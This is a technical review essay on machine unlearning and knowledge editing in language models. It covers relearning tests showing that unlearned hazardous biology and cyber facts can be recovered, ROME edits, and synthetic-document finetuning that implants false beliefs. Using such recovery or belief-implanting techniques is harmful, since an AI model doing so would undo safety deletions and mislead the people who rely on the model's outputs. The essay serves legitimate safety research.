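*Deep unlearning* is a standard for deletion that takes inference into account. A fact counts as gone only when one cannot deduce it from what the model still knows. Suppose a model knows six facts about a family, and someone wants it to forget that Dan is Ben's uncle. The model also knows ordinary rules about families, such as that a mother's brother is an uncle. It can reach the fact in four ways:

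| Route | Facts it uses |
|---|---|
| Direct | Dan is Ben's uncle |
| Reversed | Ben is Dan's nephew |
| Through Ben's mother | Carol is Ben's mother; Dan is Carol's brother |
| Through Ben's full sister | Ella is Ben's full sister; Dan is Ella's uncle |

Belief revision theory calls each of these routes a *kernel*, a set of sentences that together imply the conclusion but would not if any one were missing. Removing the conclusion requires deleting at least one sentence from every kernel. Here that means deleting the direct and reversed facts, one of the two facts about Carol, and one of the two about Ella. At least four of the six facts must be deleted, and there are four ways to choose those four.

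Which facts to delete can depend on the purpose of the deletion. If Dan requested it, it would make sense to delete the facts that mention Dan and keep the ones about Ben's mother and sister. If Ben requested it, one could do the reverse. One could also delete the rule that a mother's brother is an uncle, but that would damage the model's knowledge of every other family, and the model could still infer the deleted belief through Ella.

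This standard is harder to apply to a real model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's facts and the rules it can apply. The standard can also require removing too much, since a model with the reversal curse may know that Ben is Dan's nephew but be unable to infer that Dan is Ben's uncle. In other cases it requires removing too little, because a model can often make a good guess from evidence that doesn't strictly imply the answer, as with the coin.

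The missing premise may also lie outside the model. Cummins imagined directions to his house that list only turns and landmarks, such as two lefts, a right and a parked blue station wagon. The directions neither state nor imply his address, but anyone with a starting point and a detailed enough map could work it out. A model that had lost the address but kept the directions could do the same with access to a map.

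An edit can't permanently remove knowledge that the model can work out again, even if it removes that knowledge cleanly from the weights. Arbitrary facts and the results of long experiments are good candidates for lasting removal because a model can't recover them by reasoning alone. Deleting conclusions and many skills mostly delays their return. Deletion can still be useful if the model has to rebuild them in written reasoning that people monitor, but models can rebuild more as they get better at reasoning.

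## Do unlearning methods delete knowledge or hide it?

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model to remove specific knowledge. The standard methods mostly hide facts rather than deleting them, even arbitrary facts, if the model learned them in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text. Some methods published in 2026 do much better on the same tests. Nearly all of this evidence concerns separate facts in open models with at most 16 billion weights, and only a few experiments cover habits or skills.

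### What complete deletion would look like

Unlearning methods usually work with two sets of data. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* is data on which its performance should stay the same. The ideal result is the model you would get by training from scratch without the forget set. That takes about as much computation as the original training, so unlearning methods try to approximate the result by adjusting the trained model.

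The ideal model would not get every question about the forget set wrong, because it would simply guess. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning method. Complete removal requires

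*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, if the true year had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance. A model that always picks the wrong year fails this standard, because anyone who noticed the pattern could read off the right one.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

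Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss. *Gradient ascent* changes them to raise the loss on the forget set. On its own it can ruin the rest of the model, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a method known as gradient difference. The training program then minimises

total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + *α* × (loss on the retain set)

where *α* sets the balance between the two. A language model's loss on a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.005 raises the loss from 0.7 to 5.3, and the loss has no upper limit. The method can therefore push the probability of a true answer well below what a model that had never seen it would give. The formula also doesn't depend on where the model stores the fact. A change that blocks the answer in a late layer lowers the total loss just as well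 as one that erases the stored fact.

*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set. Its users choose one layer and a random direction *u*. They then train the model so that at each token *t* of the forget set, the layer's activations *h*(*t*) move towards a fixed multiple of *u*:

total loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² on the forget set + *α* × average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² on the retain set

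Here *h*₀(*t*) stands for the activations before unlearning, so the second term keeps the model's processing of other text as it was. RMU usually changes only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Anything the model stores elsewhere stays in place, though the later layers receive a meaningless signal when the model processes text from the forget set. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail to read the unlearned knowledge from the activations of RMU models, but people have extracted it with carefully written prompts.

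### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so researchers can compare unlearning directly with the ideal, a classifier retrained without the unwanted data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and then tried to make them unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. A classifier retrained without those 500 photographs still labelled about half of them correctly. After unlearning with any of several methods, the original classifier also labelled about half of them correctly, so it appeared never to have been trained on them.

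The team then trained the unlearned classifiers a little more on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% for many of the methods, while the retrained classifier stayed at 50%. The unlearned classifiers must have kept the information, because the extra training could not have supplied it.

The unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved much alike on typical photographs of aeroplanes. The general features of aeroplanes are enough to classify a typical photograph, so there is little specific information about it to remove. Classifying an unusual photograph requires something closer to a lookup entry, and the unlearning methods had hidden these entries without deleting them.

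### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger designed a *relearning test* that avoids retraining a large language model from scratch, which is too expensive for a routine check. They make a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some would not help with the others, but if it had only kept the model from expressing them, retraining on some might bring them all back.

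They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. They mostly used Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts appeared as ordinary sentences during unlearning but as multiple-choice questions in the test, so the model had to lose the facts and not just one way of asking about them. The results below are for unlearning that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

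| Facts to unlearn | When the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| Exam questions from unrelated groups of subjects | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| Facts relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons | Pretraining | At least 88% for all three methods |
| Birth years of invented people | Later training | Below 35% for two methods, high for RMU |

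The recovery rate would be above zero even after complete removal, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 70%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, so the model would have regained roughly four fifths of its advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger used RMU to unlearn the years of events so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the years.

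A high recovery rate is good evidence that the information was still there, but a low one doesn't prove that it was gone, because a model might hide each fact with a separate mechanism, and undoing some of these might not expose the other facts. To check how sensitive the test was, Deeb and Roger built a model that was bound to hide facts person by person. They taught it invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by training only the second half. The retain set contained other people's birth years, so the model could not simply stop answering questions about birth years. Its accuracy on the unlearned people fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case.

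The test is harder to apply to skills. Retraining a model on half the tasks in computer programming teaches it much of what it needs for the other half, so improved performance on the other half would not show that the skill had survived unlearning.

### Facts that did seem to disappear

Deeb and Roger corrected their result for invented birth years after a reviewer asked about duplicate names. In the earlier version of the experiment, retraining recovered these facts, as it did in the other three datasets. But some names had appeared more than once by mistake, with different birth years. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiment, retraining could no longer recover most of the birth years after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

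The recovery rate of less than 35% is close to what complete removal would give. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, little or no information was left to recover. The exception was RMU, which had a high recovery rate on these facts as well. This fits how RMU works, since it disrupts a few layers and leaves most of the weights unchanged.

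Deeb and Roger suspect that later training makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Another possible reason is that pretraining presents a well-known fact in many forms, which the model may store in different layers, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The invented birth years appeared in only a few similar sentences, so there may have been just one version to erase. The experiment used a single set of invented facts and doesn't directly support either explanation.

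Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts. TOFU, for example, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Invented facts let researchers control exactly what a model has seen and build a comparison model that never saw them. But a method can pass such a test and still fail on facts from pretraining, which are the ones people usually want to remove.

Invented facts aren't always easy to remove either. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that TOFU facts came back after gradient ascent and two other methods when they trained the model further on similarly worded questions about different authors. They traced this to repeated phrases in the forget set's answers. Unlearning suppressed those phrases more than the invented authors' names. Unlearning with varied wording made the facts much harder to recover. So failure on invented facts is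 a bad sign for a method, but success is only weak evidence that it will work on facts from pretraining.

### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original ones. They therefore designed methods that increase this distance on purpose. One version trains on the retain set while minimising

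total loss = loss on the retain set − *λ* × √(average of (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀ᵢ)²)

where *θ*₀ᵢ is the original value of weight *i*, and *λ* sets how strongly the method rewards distance. In the image classifiers, these methods resisted relearning significantly better than methods that changed only the outputs or activations.

This strengthens the case that unlearning deletes memorised photographs, but not yet the case that it deletes facts in language models. Distance between weights is also only a rough sign of removal, since networks with very different weights can store the same knowledge.

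### Editing the directions that retraining barely touches

Two studies from 2026 offer much the same explanation for why knowledge comes back so easily. On any set of texts, a model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only a little along many others, called the minor components. The dominant components mostly carry what the texts share with other writing. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) translated the dominant components for a set of biology texts into words and got "virus", "RNA" and very common words such as "the". The minor components responded to more specialised details.

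Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and so does retraining on similar text, which quickly reverses the change. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how much of the change came undone along each direction. For the dominant components it was often more than 90%, and for the minor ones it was much lower. Their simplified theory predicts

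share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*)

where *σ*² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If retraining undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it will undo only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Both teams therefore concentrate their edits on the minor components. Xiao and colleagues remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested this on top of MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the changes to the weights. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers after unlearning and then after the relearning test. All the facts came from pretraining, and guessing would score about 25%.

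| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3; 55.8 | 29.9; 58.8 | 27.0; 51.5 |
| With the minor-component loss | 26.0; 52.0 | 29.1; 57.5 | 29.0; 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2; 37.2 | 22.1; 29.7 | 32.7; 39.4 |
| With both | 25.9; 31.6 | 22.8; 26.4 | 25.9; 30.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and the new loss helps little without it. With both, the model scored 26.4% on the biology questions after retraining, barely better than guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%, whereas MLP Breaking alone lowered it to 58.7%.

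RepSelect, the method of Sondej and colleagues, weakens the dominant components of the weight changes used for unlearning instead of removing them. It first computes the changes that would reduce the model's knowledge of the forget set, then finds their 512 strongest components. If the weakest of the 512 has strength *λ*ₘᵢₙ, a component with strength *λ*ᵢ is multiplied by *λ*ₘᵢₙ/*λ*ᵢ, so one ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth of its size. The method then applies the resulting changes to the model in a single update.

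The team compared RepSelect with five standard methods on three models and five datasets, stopping each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. They then retrained every model on related material. RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers, relative to the original model, 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method did, with a median of 10.

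That ratio looks large partly because the standard methods achieved so little within the limit, so the probabilities are more informative. On the biology facts, the probability of the right answers in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.017 after RepSelect and rose to 0.033 after retraining. With five related examples in the prompt, another way to bring back hidden knowledge, 0.1% of answers were correct, compared with 51.7% for the original model. Retraining that targeted the minor components recovered less than ordinary retraining.

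The results were weaker for habits. Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove a habit of giving harmful answers about animal abuse. After retraining, the probability of each token in such answers was only about 13% lower than in the original model. They note that this reduction compounds over a long answer. At 0.87 of the original probability per token, a 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But a model can word a harmful answer in many ways, so making particular answers less likely doesn't mean that the habit is gone.

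These findings fit the curvature experiments by Merullo and colleagues, who found that memorised text depends more on parts of the weights that ordinary text hardly uses. Gradient ascent and RMU mostly hide facts learned in pretraining, but the best results from 2026 are close to what removal would produce in the same kind of test. Someone might still find a better way to recover the facts. For example, Xiao and colleagues leave prompting tricks and the effects of storing the weights at lower precision to future work.

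### Damage to other knowledge

An unlearning method can also remove too much. If a model uses the same activations or weights for biology and for other subjects, removing its knowledge of biology is likely to damage its knowledge of the others. The degree of this sharing is called *entanglement*. Researchers had long expected it to make unlearning harder, but earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, not the model.

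Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology made up about 3.7% of the text. They varied the share of training, from none to all, that used selective gradient masking, a method that steers knowledge of one subject into a small group of weights. Three measures of the models' activations confirmed that biology became more separate from other subjects as that share increased.

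The team then unlearned biology from all six models with three methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently, and the weight-distance method. They compared the damage to performance on other text when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, at which point the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the most entangled model than in the least entangled ones. Related subjects are medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set.

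| Unlearning method | Damage to the retained subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight distance | About 1.3 times, with overlapping margins of error | Same order, with overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

RMU did very little damage in any of the models, about a hundredth as much as the weight-distance method. Under RMU, one of the more entangled models also did about as well as the least entangled ones. The clearest evidence therefore comes from weighted gradient ascent, where the order held for both kinds of text.

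Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Selective gradient masking changes how a model learns, so the models may have differed in other ways that affected unlearning. The six models also fell into two groups, with a large jump in separation between the model that used masking for 40% of its training and the one that used it for 60%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a difference between high and low entanglement than for a steady effect at every level.

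Lower entanglement meant that raising the loss on biology did less damage elsewhere, but the team did not run a relearning test, so the models may still have contained the biology they no longer expressed. The forget set also covered a whole subject, whose facts and general principles support one another, so the results may not carry over to a single arbitrary fact.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

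Another approach is to find the weights that store a fact and change only those. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the early feed-forward layers that look up a fact rather than the later parts that extract the answer. If an edit blocks the usual way of extracting a fact but the fact still reaches the activations, someone may find another way to extract it.

Tests of localisation have been discouraging. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined methods that guess which weights matter for a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that targeting the weights these methods select is not what makes unlearning succeed. This could be because knowing the location doesn't help, or because the methods choose the wrong weights. In an ordinary model nobody knows which weights are the right ones, so comparing localisation methods shows only whether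 they agree.

Boglioni and colleagues got round this by choosing in advance which weights could store the facts. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. With 1% or 2%, the models did not memorise enough. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set.

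They then tested three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward layers that earlier research had linked to facts. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the forget and retain sets differ. SimNPO is a refined form of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates as the model forgets, and it does not try to locate the knowledge. For comparison, they also ran plain gradient difference but let it change only the weights that held the forget set. They called this the oracle because it relies on information that nobody would have about an ordinary model.

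To score each method's precision, they estimated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right group showed stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A score of 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 means none. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Precision | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens still correct | Change on an easy science test |
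|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −18 points |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | +2 points |

The two methods that try to locate facts did no better than chance at finding the right weights. The oracle's high precision was guaranteed, since it could change only those weights. The more important result is that a very simple method, when given the right location, made the model forget more than the other methods did, with little harm to the rest of the model.

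The oracle's unlearning was also the hardest to reverse for email addresses. After further training on other invented people, the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex produced many of the forgotten addresses. SimNPO's produced fewer, and the oracle's produced the fewest. But for phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO's unlearning was as hard to reverse as the oracle's despite its poor precision, so precise targeting isn't always necessary. A method with a low precision score may also have changed the right weights, as long as it changed other weights at least as much.

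The models learned these invented facts after pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found that kind of knowledge easiest to remove. The experiment also forced each group's details into a fixed set of weights, whereas an ordinary model may spread a fact much more widely. Boglioni and colleagues accept that locating knowledge may not always be realistic. The oracle's success is compatible with Lee and colleagues' negative result, because knowing the true location can help, but current methods for finding it may point to the wrong weights.

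## Can a true belief be replaced by a false one?

*Knowledge editing* means changing a trained model so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact. It tests the idea that a model stores facts as lookup entries. If a fact is one entry, overwriting that entry should be enough to change both the model's answer and whatever it infers from the fact. Most editing experiments use arbitrary facts, such as which city a building is in. Some later ones use claims that conflict with much of what a model knows.

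### ROME and the Eiffel Tower

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the best-known early method. ROME relies on *causal tracing*, which uses activation patching to find where a model retrieves a fact. The model first reads an ordinary prompt. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923. A second run adds random noise to the numbers that represent the Space Needle's name, and the probability falls to 0.001. A third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one word and one layer, or a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations held information about the answer.

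Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring activations helped most in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and in the middle layers at the last part of the subject's name. The effect at the subject's name depended on the feed-forward layers, and the team concluded that these middle feed-forward layers look up the fact.

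ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in such a layer as an associative memory, which turns a key for each subject into a value holding what the model knows about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it averages the tower's key *k*\* over a sample of texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and changes the matrix:

new *W* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

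Here *C* records how keys vary across Wikipedia text, and *Λ* is the list of numbers that makes the new matrix turn *k*\* into exactly *v*\*. The added part is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

The fraction is 1 for the tower's own key and 0 for a key that does not overlap with it. If the fraction were 0.1 for the Louvre's key, the Louvre would get a tenth of the push towards Rome.

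This one change also affected answers to related questions. When the team asked an edited copy of GPT-J how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it described a train journey to Rome and placed the tower opposite the Vatican. For a larger test, they built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with reworded versions and questions about similar subjects. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the original, and how often it still ranked the right answer higher for similar subjects.

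| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME's edits both carried over to new wordings and left similar subjects mostly unchanged. The location of the edit also mattered. The project page, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, reports that changing the attention mechanism at the end of the prompt taught the model the new sentence but not reworded versions of it. These results fit the idea of a lookup entry well, but every question about the edited fact named its subject.

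### Consequences that did not follow

*But is it really in Rome?*, an independent examination of the editing method ROME, used prompts that did not name the subject of the edit. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model responded to a prompt about a famous landmark in Rome by writing about the Colosseum, and it still placed the tower in Paris when prompted about that city. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

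ROME changes what one matrix returns for the subject's key, which the model produces when it reads the subject's name. The edit therefore works in one direction only, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and changing both a fact and its reverse takes two edits. The reversal curse follows the same pattern, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

Sometimes the edit also changed unrelated answers. After an edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The key represents the museum and not its location, which may be why the edit affected a prompt about where someone is from.

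Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such failures systematically. They call the further changes that an edit implies its *ripple effects*. Moving Rome from Italy to France, for example, should also change the country of the Colosseum. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts up to two steps away. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

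| What the test checks | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Facts about the new answer | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Other names for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Yes |
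| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sister? | No |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The researchers tested three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Edits carried over to related facts better in larger models, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. A well-known subject has more connected facts that have to change.

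Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. A model can therefore draw many of the consequences when it reads the fact, but editing the weights doesn't make it do so. Editing may not cause all of this failure, since unedited models also struggle to combine two stored facts. Later studies disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worst on two-step questions and get even worse as more steps are added, while *ChainEdit* (2025) finds logical implications the hardest category.

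### Does tracing find the right place to edit?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from traces averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace of a single fact shows where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9), although both methods work well. The team then edited each fact at several different layers and measured

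success = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of the new, false answer before and after the edit.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to overwrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding trace strength raised this only to 94.8%.

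These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to explain. But the conclusion also held for reworded questions, similar subjects and other editing methods, and even for attempts to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across these variants, the trace explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

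Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds information to the activations, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. If so, a successful edit may suppress the original fact without removing it from the weights. Location can still matter, however. Tracing finds where the activations carry a fact, which may differ from where the weights store it, and Boglioni and colleagues found that knowing which weights actually stored a fact helped with unlearning.

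### Moving one item in a ring

Editing can also damage facts that have no logical connection to the edited one. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on 2,048 items. They arranged the items in three rings, each in its own random order. The network learned 24 relations, such as "two places clockwise in the first ring", and many of these followed from one another.

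Before any edit, the network recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it was trained on, depending on the ring. It was equally accurate on relations it had to infer from their opposites, such as clockwise from anticlockwise. Its activations also formed rings, like the positions in geometric memory.

The team then used ROME to give an item a false neighbour and varied how far the new answer was from the old one. They measured the distortion of the arrangement by

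*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖

where *D*₀ and *D*₁ are tables of the distances between all pairs of items before and after the edit, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a table. The results below are for facts in a ring that ROME was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Places between old and new answer | Change in accuracy | Distortion *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.8 |
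| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this *representation shattering*. A false neighbour contradicts other relations in its own ring, as 222 + 222 = 555 contradicts neighbouring sums. But contradiction can't explain damage to the other rings, because the three rings are logically independent. The network presumably uses some of the same weights for all three.

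Even when the team used ROME to replace a wrong answer with the right one, recall fell by about 22 points on average. Among these edits, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

A two-layer network may be unusually fragile, so the team also tested Llama 3 8B, whose activations arrange the months of the year in a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about months, such as that August comes eight months after January. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the edits distorted the ring and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The decline was gradual and followed 36 edits, not one. Nishi and colleagues attribute the damage to the entangled, compressed way networks store facts.

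### Training on documents from a false world

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on thousands of invented documents that treat a false claim as true, rather than overwriting one link. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two alternatives on Llama 3.3 70B. One was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), the most convincing of 20 written by another model. The other was AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME.

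For each claim, the team first described a world in which it was true, with supporting background and consequences. Another language model then planned, wrote and revised documents from that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The team trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

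The team tested 24 false claims in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

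Only the last three groups test replacement, because the model has no true answer to overwrite for events after its training data.

### How deep does the new belief go?

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* by three properties. First, the model should use the claim in tasks and inferences that never mention it. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should use it when writing code for a smart oven, and allow for wear from higher temperatures when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

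Second, the belief should survive challenge. The team told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

Third, the implanted claim should look like real knowledge in the model's activations. The team trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones and applied it to the implanted claim and the truth it replaced. They also trained a stricter probe on implanted claims, both true and false, to test whether the activations still differed between the two.

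| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant inferences | Mostly successful | Mostly failed | Mostly successful |
| Survival under challenge | Often collapsed | Failed | Mostly survived, except some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly looked true | Mostly did not look true | Mostly looked true, except the most egregious claims |
| Stricter probe | Detected | Detected | Missed only the most plausible claims |

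AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief, and giving it more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because the method replaces one short phrase with another, so the team had to break each detailed story into many such replacements.

Claims given in the system prompt passed the ordinary truth probe, but the model often abandoned them when challenged, so passing that probe alone is weak evidence of belief. The stricter probe missed all the false claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. It recognised the rest as false, including the technical errors. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

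Longer reasoning did not undo the beliefs either. In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference.

### Why variety matters

The team also varied the documents to see what made the method work. When they used fewer kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well but was much worse at using it in distant inferences. The claim was least integrated with the rest of the model's knowledge when all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of one description. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between stating a new fact directly and implying it in varied texts.

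The credibility of the people and institutions quoted in the documents had little effect on belief. Consistency and a clear statement of the claim mattered more. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregious claims needed more. In one test with the amount of training held constant, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief in an egregious claim from 80% to 50%, but reduced belief in plausible claims only a little.

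Even so, the change to the weights can be simple. The team restricted the change in each matrix to rank one, as in ROME, and still produced strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. This training alters many matrices, while ROME alters one, but the result suggests that the variety of contexts matters more than the complexity of the change. A model trained on a fact in many contexts can retrieve it through many associations. Editing one association leaves most of the others unchanged, so changing the belief also takes new training in many contexts.

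#### Why gravity is harder than cake

The probability the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the training would work, with r² near 0.6 on most tests. Claims that contradict basic knowledge start with a low probability and also conflict with many other facts the model has learned.

An inverse cube law, for instance, would change the length of every planet's year. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. For circular orbits, and with Earth's year kept at its present length, the two laws give

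inverse square law: Jupiter's year = 5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 Earth years

inverse cube law: Jupiter's year = 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years

The true figure is 11.9. To make the false law consistent, someone would have to change what the model has learned about every planet, moon and satellite, or invent a reason why their orbits stay the same. The descriptions of false worlds can supply such reasons, but the model can still detect contradictions that they don't cover. But the claim about the golfer Dustin Johnson conflicts with little except reports of his career.

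The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the true law was still in the network.

### Tests from 2026

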